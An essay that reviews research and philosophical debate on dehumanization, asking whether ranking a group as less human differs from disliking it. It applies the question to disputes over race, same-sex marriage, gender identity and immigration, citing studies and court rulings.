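Kteily and colleagues describe a study in which Italians denied traits such as civility to Haitians and traits such as warmth to Japanese people. In each case, those who denied the traits more were less willing to help earthquake victims from that country. This is suggestive, but civility and warmth are also traits people like, so an Italian who simply disliked Haitians might have given the same answers.

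Enock, Flavell and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *No convincing evidence outgroups are denied uniquely human characteristics*. They first asked thirty people how far sixty traits were unique to humans, compared with other species, robots and angels. Participants associated both good traits and bad ones, such as jealousy and corruption, with humans. The researchers then ran seven experiments on political opponents, immigrants and criminals, balancing good human traits against bad ones. People tended to attribute the good traits more to their own group and the bad ones more to the other group. If the bad traits are as human as the good ones, these participants weren't denying the other group's humanity.

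The dispute continues. Vaes, in *Dehumanization after all*, repeated some of these experiments with the same materials and concluded that people do deny human traits to other groups. Evidence is also mixed for a related effect, infrahumanization, in which people attribute fewer complex emotions, such as regret or hope, to other groups than to their own. Earlier studies reported it among people who felt their own group was responsible for harming another, but *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (2025) failed to replicate the finding.

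Research on children shows a similar split between subtle and blatant measures. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization* reports no effect on the subtle measures when children judged classmates who didn't conform to gender norms. But *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* (2025) reports an effect on a blatant scale that runs from insect to human. The experimenter introduced the scale by saying "some of us might think some people are more like cockroaches". Hearing this from an adult may suggest to children that it's acceptable to think so, and the second result therefore needs a check like the one Kteily and colleagues ran on their own instructions.

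### Whether the ratings only express dislike

In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, the psychologist Harriet Over doubts the whole approach. She points out that comparing people to animals needn't degrade them. American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag, and calling a group pandas would be odd but not very offensive. "Rat" is an insult because people associate rats with disease and threat. Over thinks that propagandists use such words to make people hate and fear a group, and that "traitor" serves the same purpose without comparing anyone to an animal. On this view, someone who puts Muslims low on the Ascent scale may only be expressing dislike.

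The dehumanization researchers Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) replied in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over was attacking a straw man. They hold that people can see others as lacking humanness to some degree without classing them as another species. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, found Over's positive suggestions useful but the objections exaggerated.

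*The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 samples totaling 128,022 participants. Support for violence against a group correlated at 0.35 with dehumanizing it and at 0.16 with disliking it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In an analysis that included both, dehumanization still predicted support for violence, and dislike added almost nothing.

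This answers Over less clearly than it seems to, because most of the measures of dislike in those studies were mild, such as how cold people felt towards a group. Prejudiced attitudes, such as racism or homophobia, correlated with support for violence at 0.33, almost as strongly as dehumanization did. Landry and colleagues recognise that when dislike is measured weakly, dehumanization can easily look like something more than dislike.

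They therefore surveyed another 3,773 people, and also asked about contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, and whether the group was immoral or stupid. Americans rated Islamic terrorists, paedophiles and the Russian soldiers who had invaded Ukraine. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other, as did Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. In all seven samples, people who dehumanized a group more were more willing to support violence against it, even after the researchers controlled for these feelings and judgments. The relationship was weakest among Hindus and strongest among Ukrainians.

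Landry and colleagues also asked participants in six of the samples what they had meant by their ratings. Of the 1,180 people who had placed a group at 70 or lower, 59 per cent said they had meant it literally, and most of the rest said they had been expressing some other attitude. The literal answer read "in some sense, you believe they are truly less than human". Someone who thinks that torturers have lost their humanity could choose that answer without believing that torturers are biologically less human.

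We can't tell from the surveys how common such ratings are in ordinary life, because most participants were judging criminals or wartime enemies. Among Ukrainians, 71 per cent rated Russians at 70 or lower. In India, where Hindus and Muslims live side by side, 20 per cent of Hindus rated Muslims that low, and 13 per cent of Muslims rated Hindus that low.

Landry and colleagues ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Some read an article and watched videos in which Russian soldiers expressed remorse and described disobeying orders, while the others saw nothing. Those who saw the material dehumanized Russian soldiers less and were less willing to support Ukrainian war crimes against them. Both effects were moderate, at 0.48 and 0.40 standard deviations, and both replicated an earlier experiment by the same team. But the material also reduced every kind of dislike measured. In a statistical analysis,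 reduced dehumanization played the largest role in lowering support for war crimes, though this kind of analysis can't prove which attitude changed first. The experiment shows that people become less vindictive when they learn that an enemy has a conscience, but it is less clear that this happens because they see him as more human.

Other evidence suggests that dislike doesn't fully explain how people rank other groups. Landry and colleagues cite research in which people felt colder towards high-status foreign groups than towards their own, yet rated some of them as equally human or more so. In *Denying Humanity*, Bruneau, Jacoby and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged ten groups, and found different activity when they rated how evolved a group was than when they rated how much they disliked it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since two different questions might produce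 different activity whatever the answers meant.

### Cruelty towards people seen as human

The philosopher Kate Manne and the psychologist Paul Bloom raise a different objection, that much cruelty depends on seeing the victim as a person. In *Humanism* (2016), Manne criticises the idea that people mistreat others because they fail to recognise them as human. Bloom makes a similar case in *Beastly* (2017), an essay for the *New Yorker*. According to Cognition and Culture's *How human are the dehumanised?*, he quotes Manne's point that a being with reason and judgment could also manipulate, humiliate or shame you. We can resent a rival or punish a traitor only if we think of him as someone who knows what he is doing.

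The details of atrocities often fit this view. Over, drawing on Manne and Bloom, observes that nobody kills a rat in public to warn other rats, or forces it to watch other rats die. Nazi propaganda called Jews parasites but also swindlers, thieves and plotters, sometimes in the same pamphlet. Mieth and Rosenthal would say that perpetrators treat such victims as negative ends.

Experiments by Rai and colleagues (2017), which Over describes, suggest that both sides may be right about different kinds of harm. People who denied that sweatshop labourers could make plans or feel love and pain were more willing to endorse sweatshops. But thinking about a potential victim's mental states made people more willing to support violence they saw as morally deserved. Exploiting someone is easier if you don't think about her mind, but revenge requires a victim who can understand why he is suffering.

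The philosopher David Livingstone Smith agrees that perpetrators recognise their victims as human, but denies that this rules out dehumanization. In *Real Dehumanization*, Smith (2025) argues that perpetrators see their victims as wholly human and wholly subhuman at once. They can see that the victims are human beings, but people they trust as experts tell them otherwise, and they believe both. The contradiction makes the victims seem monstrous, just as a werewolf is more disturbing than a wolf.

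Smith gives the example of Maria, who took part in a 1993 riot in the Romanian village of Hadareni in which a mob murdered three Roma men. She told a reporter that Roma "are not really people" and also that they were criminals, which only people can be. Manne would take the first remark as an insult. Smith thinks Maria sincerely believed both, and that critics reject this interpretation because they expect people's minds to be more consistent than they are.

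Ben Phillips offers a simpler explanation in *‘They’re Not True Humans’*. He presents evidence that people use "human" in two senses, one descriptive and one that depends on moral character. Maria could then have thought, without contradicting herself, that Roma were human only in the descriptive sense. This also fits the answers Landry and colleagues received, since people who said they meant their low ratings literally often described the group as evil or depraved.

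Phillips's explanation doesn't fit all of Smith's cases. Werner Catel, a German paediatrician involved in the Nazi programme of killing disabled children, was still defending such killing in 1964, when he told *Der Spiegel* that these children would never become human beings with reason and a soul. He wasn't accusing them of bad character, and it's hard to read his words as a figure of speech. But Catel's case doesn't require Smith's contradiction either, because he may simply have believed the children weren't human.

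Smith defines dehumanization as conceiving of people as having, by their very nature, less intrinsic value than human beings. This definition is closer to this topic than the psychologists' definitions are, but it doesn't cover the nurse who cares less whether some of her patients live, because she doesn't rank them below human beings. Manne's objection to dehumanization as an explanation of cruelty doesn't apply to the nurse's attitude either.

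### What the measures could show about counting for less

People can regard someone as counting for less by giving less weight to that person's interests, accepting fewer limits on what others may do to them, or granting them less authority. The measures of how people rank groups are more relevant to some of these than to others.

| What researchers asked | What it could show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
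| How evolved a group is | None of the three directly | How people would treat the group |
| Whether a group has animal-like traits | Less authority, if people think it irrational or childish | Whether people overrule its members more readily |
| Whether a group has machine-like traits | Less weight to interests, if people think it feels less | Whether equal pain counts for less |
| Who should get visas, money or sympathy | Less weight to interests | The same claim made by a favoured group |
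| Whether to support torture or killing | Weaker limits | The same act against a favoured group |

The fourth row comes from a second study by Kteily and colleagues, in which 130 Americans answered questions about Arabs. They divided visas among five groups of applicants. They also read about an Arab teenager and a white teenager who were caught shoplifting together, but the police took away only the Arab boy. Participants who rated Arabs as less evolved gave them fewer visas and felt less anger and compassion about the boy, even after the researchers controlled for dislike of Arabs. Participants could also split 50 cents between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen, and those who dehumanized Arabs gave less to the drone victims.

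These results suggest, but don't establish, that people discount the interests of other groups. Someone might prefer to help victims in Boston because they are fellow citizens, much as a father helps his own daughter first. Nobody read a version of the shoplifting story in which the police took only the white boy. Nobody had to choose between lives either, as the paramedic does with Anna and Ben. A study of that choice would have to keep the injuries the same and change only the patients' group. Landry and colleagues did ask a nearly direct question about moral worth, whether Russian soldiers are "worthless", but they left the answers out of their analysis.

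The evidence on limits is better, because people who support executing prisoners or bombing civilians support crossing a limit. Even so, the surveys measured stated support, not behavior, and didn't cover whether respondents would accept the same acts against their own side. Someone who thinks any army may execute prisoners has a terrible view of war but isn't ranking one group below another.

Research on dehumanization has hardly measured authority. The traits on Haslam's list, such as rationality and maturity, come closest, but thinking that a group is immature isn't the same as ignoring its members when they refuse something. Researchers could test this by describing a patient who refuses an operation, changing only the patient's group, and asking whether the doctor should accept the refusal. Without such tests, they could easily miss the most benevolent kind of unequal regard. Landry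 and colleagues mention that some European colonisers may have felt warmly towards indigenous peoples while believing that they lacked a rational soul. Such a coloniser might report warm feelings and oppose all violence, yet still think it right to make every important decision for indigenous people.

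## Disputes over race, marriage, gender and immigration

Someone who wants, out of kindness, to make every decision for another people would be surprised to hear that he regards them as less. People accused of this today usually deny it too, and many are sincere. A baker who won't make a cake for two grooms says he has nothing against gay people. A voter who wants less immigration says she is looking after her own country and would expect foreigners to look after theirs. Asking them how they feel about the group won't settle the matter, because their critics often accept the answer and still make the accusation.

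### What dignitary harm is

The American philosopher John Corvino calls the wrong these critics have in mind "dignitary harm". He discusses it in *Debating Religious Liberty and Discrimination* (2017), written with two opponents, Ryan Anderson and Sherif Girgis. Yenor (2018) quotes his definition in *Ryan Anderson and the Continuing Challenge to Religious Liberty* as "the harm involved in treating people as having less than equal moral standing". Corvino's example is a lesbian customer who was happily shopping for a wedding cake until the owner refused to bake her one. The Oregon authorities at first ordered the bakery to pay $135,000, which Corvino thought right in principle but perhaps too much.

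In that shop, the owner refused the customer something that other couples could buy, the customer felt humiliated, and anyone who heard the story learned that a business could turn such couples away. Each of these can happen without the others. A landlord who throws away every application from gay couples and politely tells them the flat is taken treats them as lesser even if they never find out. A customer who mistakes a tired assistant's rudeness for contempt may feel lesser even though nobody has treated him that way. A café owner who serves everyone alike may have left an old "whites only" sign over a side door, where black customers can still read it.

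Corvino defines dignitary harm by how people are treated, but his critics often attack the idea that hurt feelings are a harm. In Public Discourse (2017), Girgis describes dignitary harm as the distress of meeting ideas that people find offensive or demeaning. Kao, in *303 Creative v. Elenis*, also describes it in terms of subjective feelings. The critics would have a good case if dignitary harm were only distress, because American law protects a great deal of hurtful speech, and a religious baker also suffers when officials call him a bigot. But the landlord's applicants felt nothing and still have a complaint, so the harm Corvino defines can't consist of distress.

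The message a refusal sends matters most in places open to the public. *Free Speech and the "Unique Evils" of Public Accommodations Discrimination* explains that courts traditionally awarded damages for the indignity itself, because a cinema ticket or a hamburger was worth too little to deter a business from turning people away. The refusal also happened in front of other customers. Simpson (2013), in *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech*, examines the similar argument that hate speech helps sustain social structures that lower the status of the groups it targets.

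Anderson and Girgis accept a limited version of this. According to Yenor, they recognise a "social harm" when a reasonable observer would think that a business refused people because it saw their group as inferior. Yenor supports their cause but thinks they have conceded too much, because both sides will now argue about what each refusal means. He is right that they will, but it's hard to explain what was wrong with segregated lunch counters, beyond the inconvenience, without having that argument.

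Corvino (2019), in *Puzzles About Bigotry*, defines bigotry as stubborn and unjustified contempt towards a group, typically within a larger system of subordination. Someone can therefore hold a view that demeans people, and vote for it, without being a bigot, because they may be neither stubborn nor contemptuous. Corvino also considers it unproductive to argue over the word, because we can't see into other people's minds and because whether their attitude is unjustified depends on the question in dispute.

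Asking both sides the same questions is more useful. Whose claim gets too little weight, and does it concern their interests, the limits on what others may do to them, or their authority over their own lives? Would either side accept its own reasoning if it counted against them? What would each side have to learn to change its mind?

### Average differences between races

Suppose Martin believes that black Americans are on average less intelligent than white Americans and that genes explain part of the difference. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued in *The Bell Curve* (1994) that genes probably contributed to the difference. Martin supports equal rights and is courteous to everyone. His neighbour Denise, who is black, learns of his belief and says that he regards her as less. He answers that his belief is only about averages.

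Martin's opinion is poorly supported. Average test scores differ between racial groups, but nobody has shown that genes explain any of the gap, which has narrowed since the 1970s, and everyday racial categories match human genetic variation badly. His best defence doesn't depend on his being right, though. Singer has long argued that the case for equality would hold even if such claims were true, because equal consideration doesn't depend on equal abilities. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding didn't make him lord of other people's persons or property.

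A group's average is also a poor guide to its individual members. Suppose two groups' average scores differ by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and scores in both follow a bell curve. Then 38 per cent of the lower-scoring group do better than the average member of the other group. If we pick one person at random from each, the one from the lower-scoring group does better 42 per cent of the time. Once Martin knows that Denise runs a pharmacy, he learns almost nothing more about her from her group's average.

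American employment law applies a similar principle even when the generalisation is true. Women live longer than men on average, so the Los Angeles water and power department made its female employees pay almost 15 per cent more into their pension fund. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination under a statute that also covers race. It reasoned that the law protects individuals, and that many women don't live as long as the average man.

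Critics of Singer's defence can accept all this and still doubt that people keep the belief and the principle apart. *Moral Equality and Natural Inferiority* (Thomas 2005) examines the psychological difficulty of respecting people whom one thinks naturally inferior. Thomas accepts that Kant's principle covered everyone, but suspects that Kant's contemptuous remark about a black carpenter showed his real attitude better than the principle did. He argues that if members of a race really were vastly less intelligent than everyone else, respecting them properly would be so difficult that we might blame people less for failing. Hill and Boxill, whom he is answering, hold that lower intelligence would not reduce anyone's moral worth. Both claims could be true, since people could have equal moral worth even if others found it hard to respect them properly.

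Thomas's argument is about vast differences, and he notes that believers in racial inferiority have usually set a ceiling on what any member of the race could achieve. Martin says he believes nothing of the kind, so anyone making the charge against him has to show that his belief about averages affects how he treats Denise's claims. Suppose she and a white neighbour both tell the residents' association that a junction is dangerous, and Martin checks only Denise's reasoning. He would be discounting her authority on grounds that his own statistics don't support. Corvino's account of bigotry suggests also asking whether Martin would give up the belief if he saw good evidence against it. If he accepts any study that supports it and finds fault with every study that doesn't, his belief doesn't rest only on the evidence.

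Some philosophers think Denise needn't show even this much. Rima Basu argues that we can wrong people by what we believe about them, as a man might wrong his wife by concluding from thin evidence that she is having an affair. On this view, Martin wrongs Denise by believing something insulting on such weak grounds. Singer's defenders can reply that beliefs should depend on evidence, not on the feelings of the people they concern. If Martin's evidence is as weak as it seems, both positions give him reason to drop the belief, and they disagree only about whether he also owes Denise an apology.

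Denise's view is also open to question, because men commit most violent crime, and a man who hears someone say so doesn't usually conclude that she ranks him below women. So believing in an unflattering average difference can't by itself amount to regarding people as less. Denise can answer that nobody ever used crime statistics to stop men from voting or owning property, whereas people used claims about black people's intelligence for centuries to justify slavery and segregation. She is then assuming that people still connect the belief about intelligence with a ranking. Martin thinks they no longer have to, and deciding between them would require evidence about how people who share his belief behave.

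### Marriage

In 2012 Jack Phillips, a Christian baker in Colorado, refused to make a wedding cake for two men, Charlie Craig and David Mullins. He offered to sell them birthday cakes, cookies and brownies instead. Anderson (2018), in *Disagreement Is Not Always Discrimination*, argues that the refusal did not rank anyone below anyone else. Phillips also turned down orders for Halloween cakes and for a cake to celebrate a divorce. On Anderson's account, Phillips objected to the occasion, so his reasons needn't have included any idea about gay people, good or bad.

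Anderson's argument depends on what he calls the conjugal view of marriage, which other natural-law writers share. On this view, only a man and a woman can marry, because marriage is a bodily as well as an emotional union, of the kind that can create children and give them a mother and a father. Anderson points out that Plato and the Stoic Musonius Rufus praised the union of men and women although same-sex relations were common in their societies, so ignorance or hostility can't explain the view. Bans on interracial marriage, by contrast, existed only in societies with a racial caste system, and in America they began in Maryland in 1661 as a result of slavery. Anderson infers that opposing interracial marriage meant ranking a race lower, but that someone can oppose same-sex marriage without ranking anyone lower.

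He accepts that some refusals would signal that gay people count for less than other citizens. Examples could include a hospital denying gay patients chemotherapy or a baker refusing to sell them brownies. Corvino cites a similar real case from 2016, when a baker in Toledo, Ohio, cancelled a woman's birthday cake order after learning from Facebook that she was in a same-sex relationship.

Corvino answers the wedding case with a comparison. In 1964 Maurice Bessinger, who owned barbecue restaurants in South Carolina, wouldn't let black customers eat in his dining rooms, though he sold them takeaway food. He said integration was against the will of God. Corvino imagines a milder "Baker Bessinger", who serves customers of all races and makes wedding cakes for black couples and white couples, but politely declines to make one for an interracial couple. If Phillips objected only to an occasion,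 then so does Baker Bessinger. Real institutions have reasoned like this. Bob Jones University, for example, admitted black students from 1971 but forbade interracial dating until 2000.

Anderson would reply that such a baker's objection comes from a racist system, and that gay people never faced an equivalent of Jim Crow. There were no separate water fountains for them, but some American states made gay sex a crime until 2003, and the federal government dismissed gay employees for decades. Corvino can also stipulate that his baker is sincere and has no wish to oppress anyone. To distinguish that baker from Phillips, Anderson then has to say that the spouses' sex matters to what marriage is and their race doesn't, which is what he and Corvino disagree about.

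The dispute therefore depends on whether the conjugal view is true or at least reasonable. Critics usually object that a man and a woman in their seventies may marry although they can't have children. Natural-law writers reply that the couple can still form the same kind of bodily union. Critics then ask why that union should matter so much when it can't produce a child, and why it should outweigh the interests of two men who have shared a home for thirty years. If there is a good answer, the traditional rule demeans the two men no more than it demeans two sisters, but otherwise it burdened them without justification.

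Even then, it wouldn't follow that everyone who defended the rule gave gay people's interests too little weight, since people can make honest mistakes about what an institution is for. Critics would have to show that these reasons appear only when gay couples are involved. A politician who says that marriage exists for the sake of children, but has never taken an interest in divorce, invites suspicion. Phillips's refusal to make a divorce cake counts in his favour. Some opponents of same-sex marriage have used a much worse argument, that gay men always had the same right as other men to marry a woman. Virginia similarly defended its ban on interracial marriage by arguing that it punished black and white spouses alike, and the US Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Loving v. Virginia* (1967).

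Anderson also thinks that a ruling against Phillips would demean people who hold a decent conviction by treating it as bigotry, and would give too little weight to Phillips's authority over what he makes and celebrates. An obvious answer is that a law against refusing customers binds every baker, including an atheist who would rather not bake for a church. But some members of the Colorado commission that judged Phillips had shown the kind of unequal regard they accused him of, by speaking of his religion with hostility. In 2018 the Supreme Court overturned the commission's decision because it hadn't given him a fair hearing.

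In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), which established the right to same-sex marriage, the Supreme Court said that many opponents of same-sex marriage reason from "decent and honorable" premises, but also that excluding gay couples by law demeans them. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, found it hard to reconcile these statements. Corvino thinks they are easy to reconcile, because the first is about people's intentions and the second is about the effect of a law. In November 2025 the court declined to hear a case that asked it to overrule the decision.

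Courts have since had to decide which refusals the law may forbid. Corvino helpfully distinguishes refusing to sell a design to anyone from refusing to sell a product because of how the customer will use it. Marjorie Silva, a Denver baker, refused in 2014 to make a cake showing two grooms crossed out with a red X. She objected to the design, which she wouldn't have sold to anyone, and she offered the customer a Bible-shaped cake and a bag of icing so that he could write his own message. Phillips refused before anyone had discussed a design, because of how the couple would use the cake. Justice Gorsuch answered that Phillips wouldn't sell a "cake celebrating same-sex marriage" to anyone either. Corvino objects that describing products this way would let Bessinger say that he simply didn't sell barbecue for interracial dining.

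In *Lee v Ashers Baking Company* (2018), a case like Silva's, the UK Supreme Court held that Christian bakers in Belfast hadn't discriminated when they refused to ice a cake with the words "Support Gay Marriage", because they objected to the message and not to the customer. American law has moved some way towards Phillips. *The Reality Principle* read the 2018 decision in his case as allowing the state's interest in preventing dignitary harm to defeat most religious claims to an exemption. But in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that Colorado couldn't force a designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because the websites would be her own speech. Both sides had agreed that she would work with gay clients on other projects. The ruling protects people who make expressive products but doesn't settle whether their refusals demean anyone.

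Outside business, the law mostly does not regulate such attitudes. *Discrimination-Free Zones and Free-to-Discriminate Zones* notes that a state can forbid a baker to refuse to sell a cake to a same-sex couple, but can't stop him from signing petitions against same-sex marriage. It also notes that some dating apps let users filter people by race.

### Gender

The legal scholar Gary Francione thinks arguments about transgender people mix up two kinds of claim. In *The Transgender-Rights Issue* (The Philosophers' Magazine), he describes equality claims as claims to be free from discrimination in basic goods such as jobs, housing and education, and belief claims as demands that others accept certain beliefs as true, or at least act as if they did.

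Francione illustrates the difference with a Catholic called John. If an employer rejects John because of his religion, John has an equality claim that nearly everyone would support. But John can't complain of discrimination if his colleagues don't believe that bread and wine become the body and blood of Jesus, or if the local Methodists decline to have a Mass in their church. Francione then imagines Jane, a transgender woman. If a landlord or a university turns Jane away for being transgender, that is discrimination. But Francione holds that a liberal society can't require Jane's colleagues to believe that Jane is a woman, to use "she", or to share the women's toilets with Jane. He compares the inner sense of being a woman to a soul, since nobody else can verify it.

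Philosophers on the other side say that refusing to accept someone's gender discounts her authority to say who she is. Talia Mae Bettcher, in *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009), argues that this authority is ethical, so even if a person is wrong about herself, others aren't entitled to announce who she is on her behalf. Stephanie Kapusta argues in *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability* (2016) that using the wrong gender terms can damage transgender people's self-respect and deprive them of the words they need to define their own gender. Robin Dembroff and Daniel Wodak, in *He/She/They/Ze* (2018), extend the argument to people who identify as neither men nor women, and say that we have a duty not to call them "he" or "she". On these views, a colleague who insists on calling Jane "he" resembles the doctor who won't believe a woman's account of her own pain.

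Francione has a strong case about belief itself, since nobody can believe something on request. But his second group of claims includes several different things. An atheist who calls John's priest "Father Michael" hasn't professed the Catholic faith, and most people would think him rude if he insisted on "Mr Kelly". When Cassius Clay converted to Islam and became Muhammad Ali, his opponent Ernie Terrell kept calling him Clay. Terrell didn't have to share Ali's religion, but Ali had good reason to feel insulted. In *The Limits of Identity*, Whittaker (2022) also rejects full acceptance of transgender people's self-identification, but agrees that calling people by the names they prefer is generally reasonable.

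Pronouns are a harder case than names. If "she" means that someone is female, then a colleague who thinks Jane is male would be saying something he believes is false by calling her "she". If "she" only indicates how a person lives and presents herself, refusing to use it is more like calling Muhammad Ali "Clay". English speakers use the word in both ways and disagree about which is correct, so one person can see a refusal as honesty while another sees it as contempt.

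In the dispute over the women's toilets, a manager could weigh Jane's interests in safety and in not being singled out against the other women's interests in privacy without asking anybody to say what a woman is, and might solve the problem by installing separate lockable rooms. The other women can also complain of unequal regard if the manager dismisses their objections as prejudice without listening. In sport, a good deal depends on how much of the physical advantage from male puberty remains after treatment to lower testosterone, which is a question for physiologists.

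Whittaker attacks the idea of authority directly. The philosopher Rebecca Tuvel argued in 2017 that if we should accept people's own account of their gender, we should also accept Rachel Dolezal, an American activist who was born white and identifies as black. Whittaker agrees that the two cases go together, but argues that because we needn't accept that Dolezal is black, or that people who identify as non-human are non-human, self-identification can't be enough in Jane's case either. A defender of Jane could answer that being black depends on ancestry in a way that being a woman doesn't. Whittaker would reply that, until recently, most people thought sex was just as fixed as ancestry.

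The philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, a transgender woman, takes a view between these positions. Whittaker quotes her as saying that being a transgender woman means being born with a male body and having a deep and lasting wish for a female one. She compares this to adoption. Everyone knows that adoptive parents aren't biological parents, but it would be very rude to tell them they aren't their child's real parents. Whittaker objects that adoptive parents don't change their bodies to resemble their children, but the comparison is about filling a social role, so this doesn't affect it. On Chappell's view, someone could agree with Francione about biology and still think calling Jane "he" was wrong.

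A colleague's disagreement with Jane doesn't by itself show that he regards Jane as less of an end. It would help to know how he treats what other people say about themselves. If a man says that he is a Buddhist or is attracted to women, we normally take his word for it. If he says that he is two metres tall, we may look at him and doubt it. Bettcher thinks gender is more like the first two claims, and Francione thinks being a woman is more like the third. A colleague who sincerely agrees with Francione may have no lower regard for Jane than for anyone else. But his view of biology doesn't explain his behaviour if he uses everybody's preferred nickname except Jane's, or keeps raising the subject after Jane has asked him to stop.

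Courts have mostly accepted transgender people's equality claims but have been more cautious about other questions in the dispute. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that firing someone for being transgender is unlawful sex discrimination, but declined to rule on toilets or changing rooms. In *For Women Scotland v Scottish Ministers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex. It added that the Act still protects transgender people from discrimination, and that it wasn't the court's job to settle the public argument over the meaning of gender. In *Forstater v CGD Europe* (2021), a British employment appeal tribunal ruled that the law protects the belief that sex can't change, but said this didn't allow people to misgender their colleagues with impunity.

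The US Supreme Court's interim order in *Trump v. Orr* shows how much can depend on how a policy is described. In November 2025, the Court let the government print only people's sex at birth on new passports while a lawsuit continued. The majority compared this to printing their country of birth, saying that both merely record a historical fact. The transgender people who had sued risk suspicion and harassment each time they show a passport that doesn't match their appearance. One can accept that description and still ask whether the majority gave enough weight to this risk.

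### Citizens and immigrants

People who want to restrict immigration often compare their country to a family. A father may help his daughter before a stranger without thinking that she matters more, and perhaps voters may likewise put their fellow citizens first. The political philosopher David Miller defends a view like this in *Strangers in Our Midst* (2016). He holds that everyone has equal moral worth, but that citizens have special duties to one another because they share institutions and a political life, and may therefore decide who joins them.

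Joseph Carens had already replied to such arguments in *Aliens and Citizens* (1987), where he compared citizenship of a rich democracy to a feudal privilege, because people get it by birth and it greatly improves their chances in life. On this view, the citizen resembles the noble who takes the last seat in the boat. The family comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the father helps his child with his own time and money, while a border guard uses force to stop a foreigner from renting a flat from a citizen who wants him as a tenant.

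How much priority citizens claim over foreigners matters. Suppose that Samuel, a builder, earns £4,000 a year at home and could earn £24,000 in a richer country, and that his arrival would cost the local builders £2,000 a year between them. A voter who refuses him on these numbers alone counts each pound of the locals' money as worth more than ten of Samuel's, although he is much poorer. Few people would defend so steep a discount if it were spelled out. But the numbers may not be the voter's reason. Someone who turns away a lodger because it is her house isn't claiming that the lodger's need for a room is a tenth as important as her own peace and quiet. Carens would answer that the lodger can try next door, whereas Samuel will face border controls in every rich country.

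Some of the disagreement is about facts. The US National Academies of Sciences (2016) found that immigration had little effect on the overall wages of native-born Americans in the long run. Wage losses were most likely among earlier immigrants and people who hadn't finished high school. A voter who opposes immigration because she believes it makes everybody poorer should reconsider. A voter who worries about the poorest workers has a better case, though she should also support other policies that help them.

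Miller's opponents must also ask whether they would accept their own reasoning in other cases. Many people who favour open borders also think that indigenous peoples may keep outsiders from settling on their land, as Kant came to think when he required a contract for settlement. They can reply that the settlers came with guns and took the land, whereas Samuel does not intend to do so. But their view of indigenous peoples still implies that a people can have a claim to decide who joins it, and they need to explain how strong that claim is when the newcomers are poor and peaceful.

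If voters favour citizens because they share a life with them, all foreigners should have about the same claim to admission, apart from refugees and relatives. But the US Immigration Act of 1924 gave large quotas to northern and western Europeans, small ones to southern and eastern Europeans, and almost entirely excluded Asians. None of these people were citizens, so partiality to fellow citizens can't explain the difference. Defenders of such rules have said that some groups fit in more easily, and a government may reasonably care whether newcomers speak the language. We can test that reason by asking whether the government would admit an Indian doctor who speaks fluent English before a Norwegian who doesn't.

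Partiality also justifies helping some people first more readily than it justifies harming others. A father may buy medicine for his daughter before he helps other children, but he may not take it from another child. According to Law360's *10 Years After Obergefell, Dignity Rights Hang In The Balance*, American courts often let border security outweigh severe harm to migrants' dignity. It cites the thousands of children whom the first Trump administration separated from their parents and detained. Officials who defend such a policy by saying that they put citizens first would also have to argue that they had no other way to enforce the law, and that they would accept the same treatment of citizens' children for a comparable offence.

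American constitutional law allows the federal government to treat foreigners differently but sets some limits. In *Mathews v. Diaz* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that denied some immigrants a form of medical insurance, observing that Congress regularly makes immigration rules that it couldn't apply to citizens. In *Plyler v. Doe* (1982), it held that Texas couldn't shut children out of free public schools because they were in the country unlawfully. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in 2012, ruling that benefits for asylum seekers, unchanged since 1993, were too low for a decent existence. It held that considerations of migration policy, such as the government's interest in not attracting more migrants, can't reduce what human dignity requires.

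The way a state treats immigrants can also harm citizens. In 2025 a federal judge ordered immigration officers in the Los Angeles area not to stop people merely because they looked Latino, spoke Spanish or accented English, and were at a place or in a job where unlawful immigrants often work. The Supreme Court suspended the order that September, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, without a majority opinion. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that ethnicity alone could not justify a stop but could be a relevant factor, and that officers promptly release people they find are in the country legally. Justice Sotomayor replied that the government had in effect made all Latinos in low-paid jobs subject to seizure at any time.

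When officers stop a Latino citizen outside a car wash, partiality towards citizens can't explain the stop, because he is a citizen. Kavanaugh's side can say that the officers are following a statistic, and that the delay is a small burden in an area with many unlawful immigrants. The citizen can answer that he bears this burden again and again while white citizens never do, so the limits on what the police may do are weaker for him. The charge that the officers regard him as less of an end would be hard to resist if they kept him for an hour after he had shown his driving licence, or if they wouldn't use equally accurate statistics to stop white people. If the stops are brief and rare, the complaint is weaker, although he might still reasonably ask why his neighbours never have to prove that they belong.
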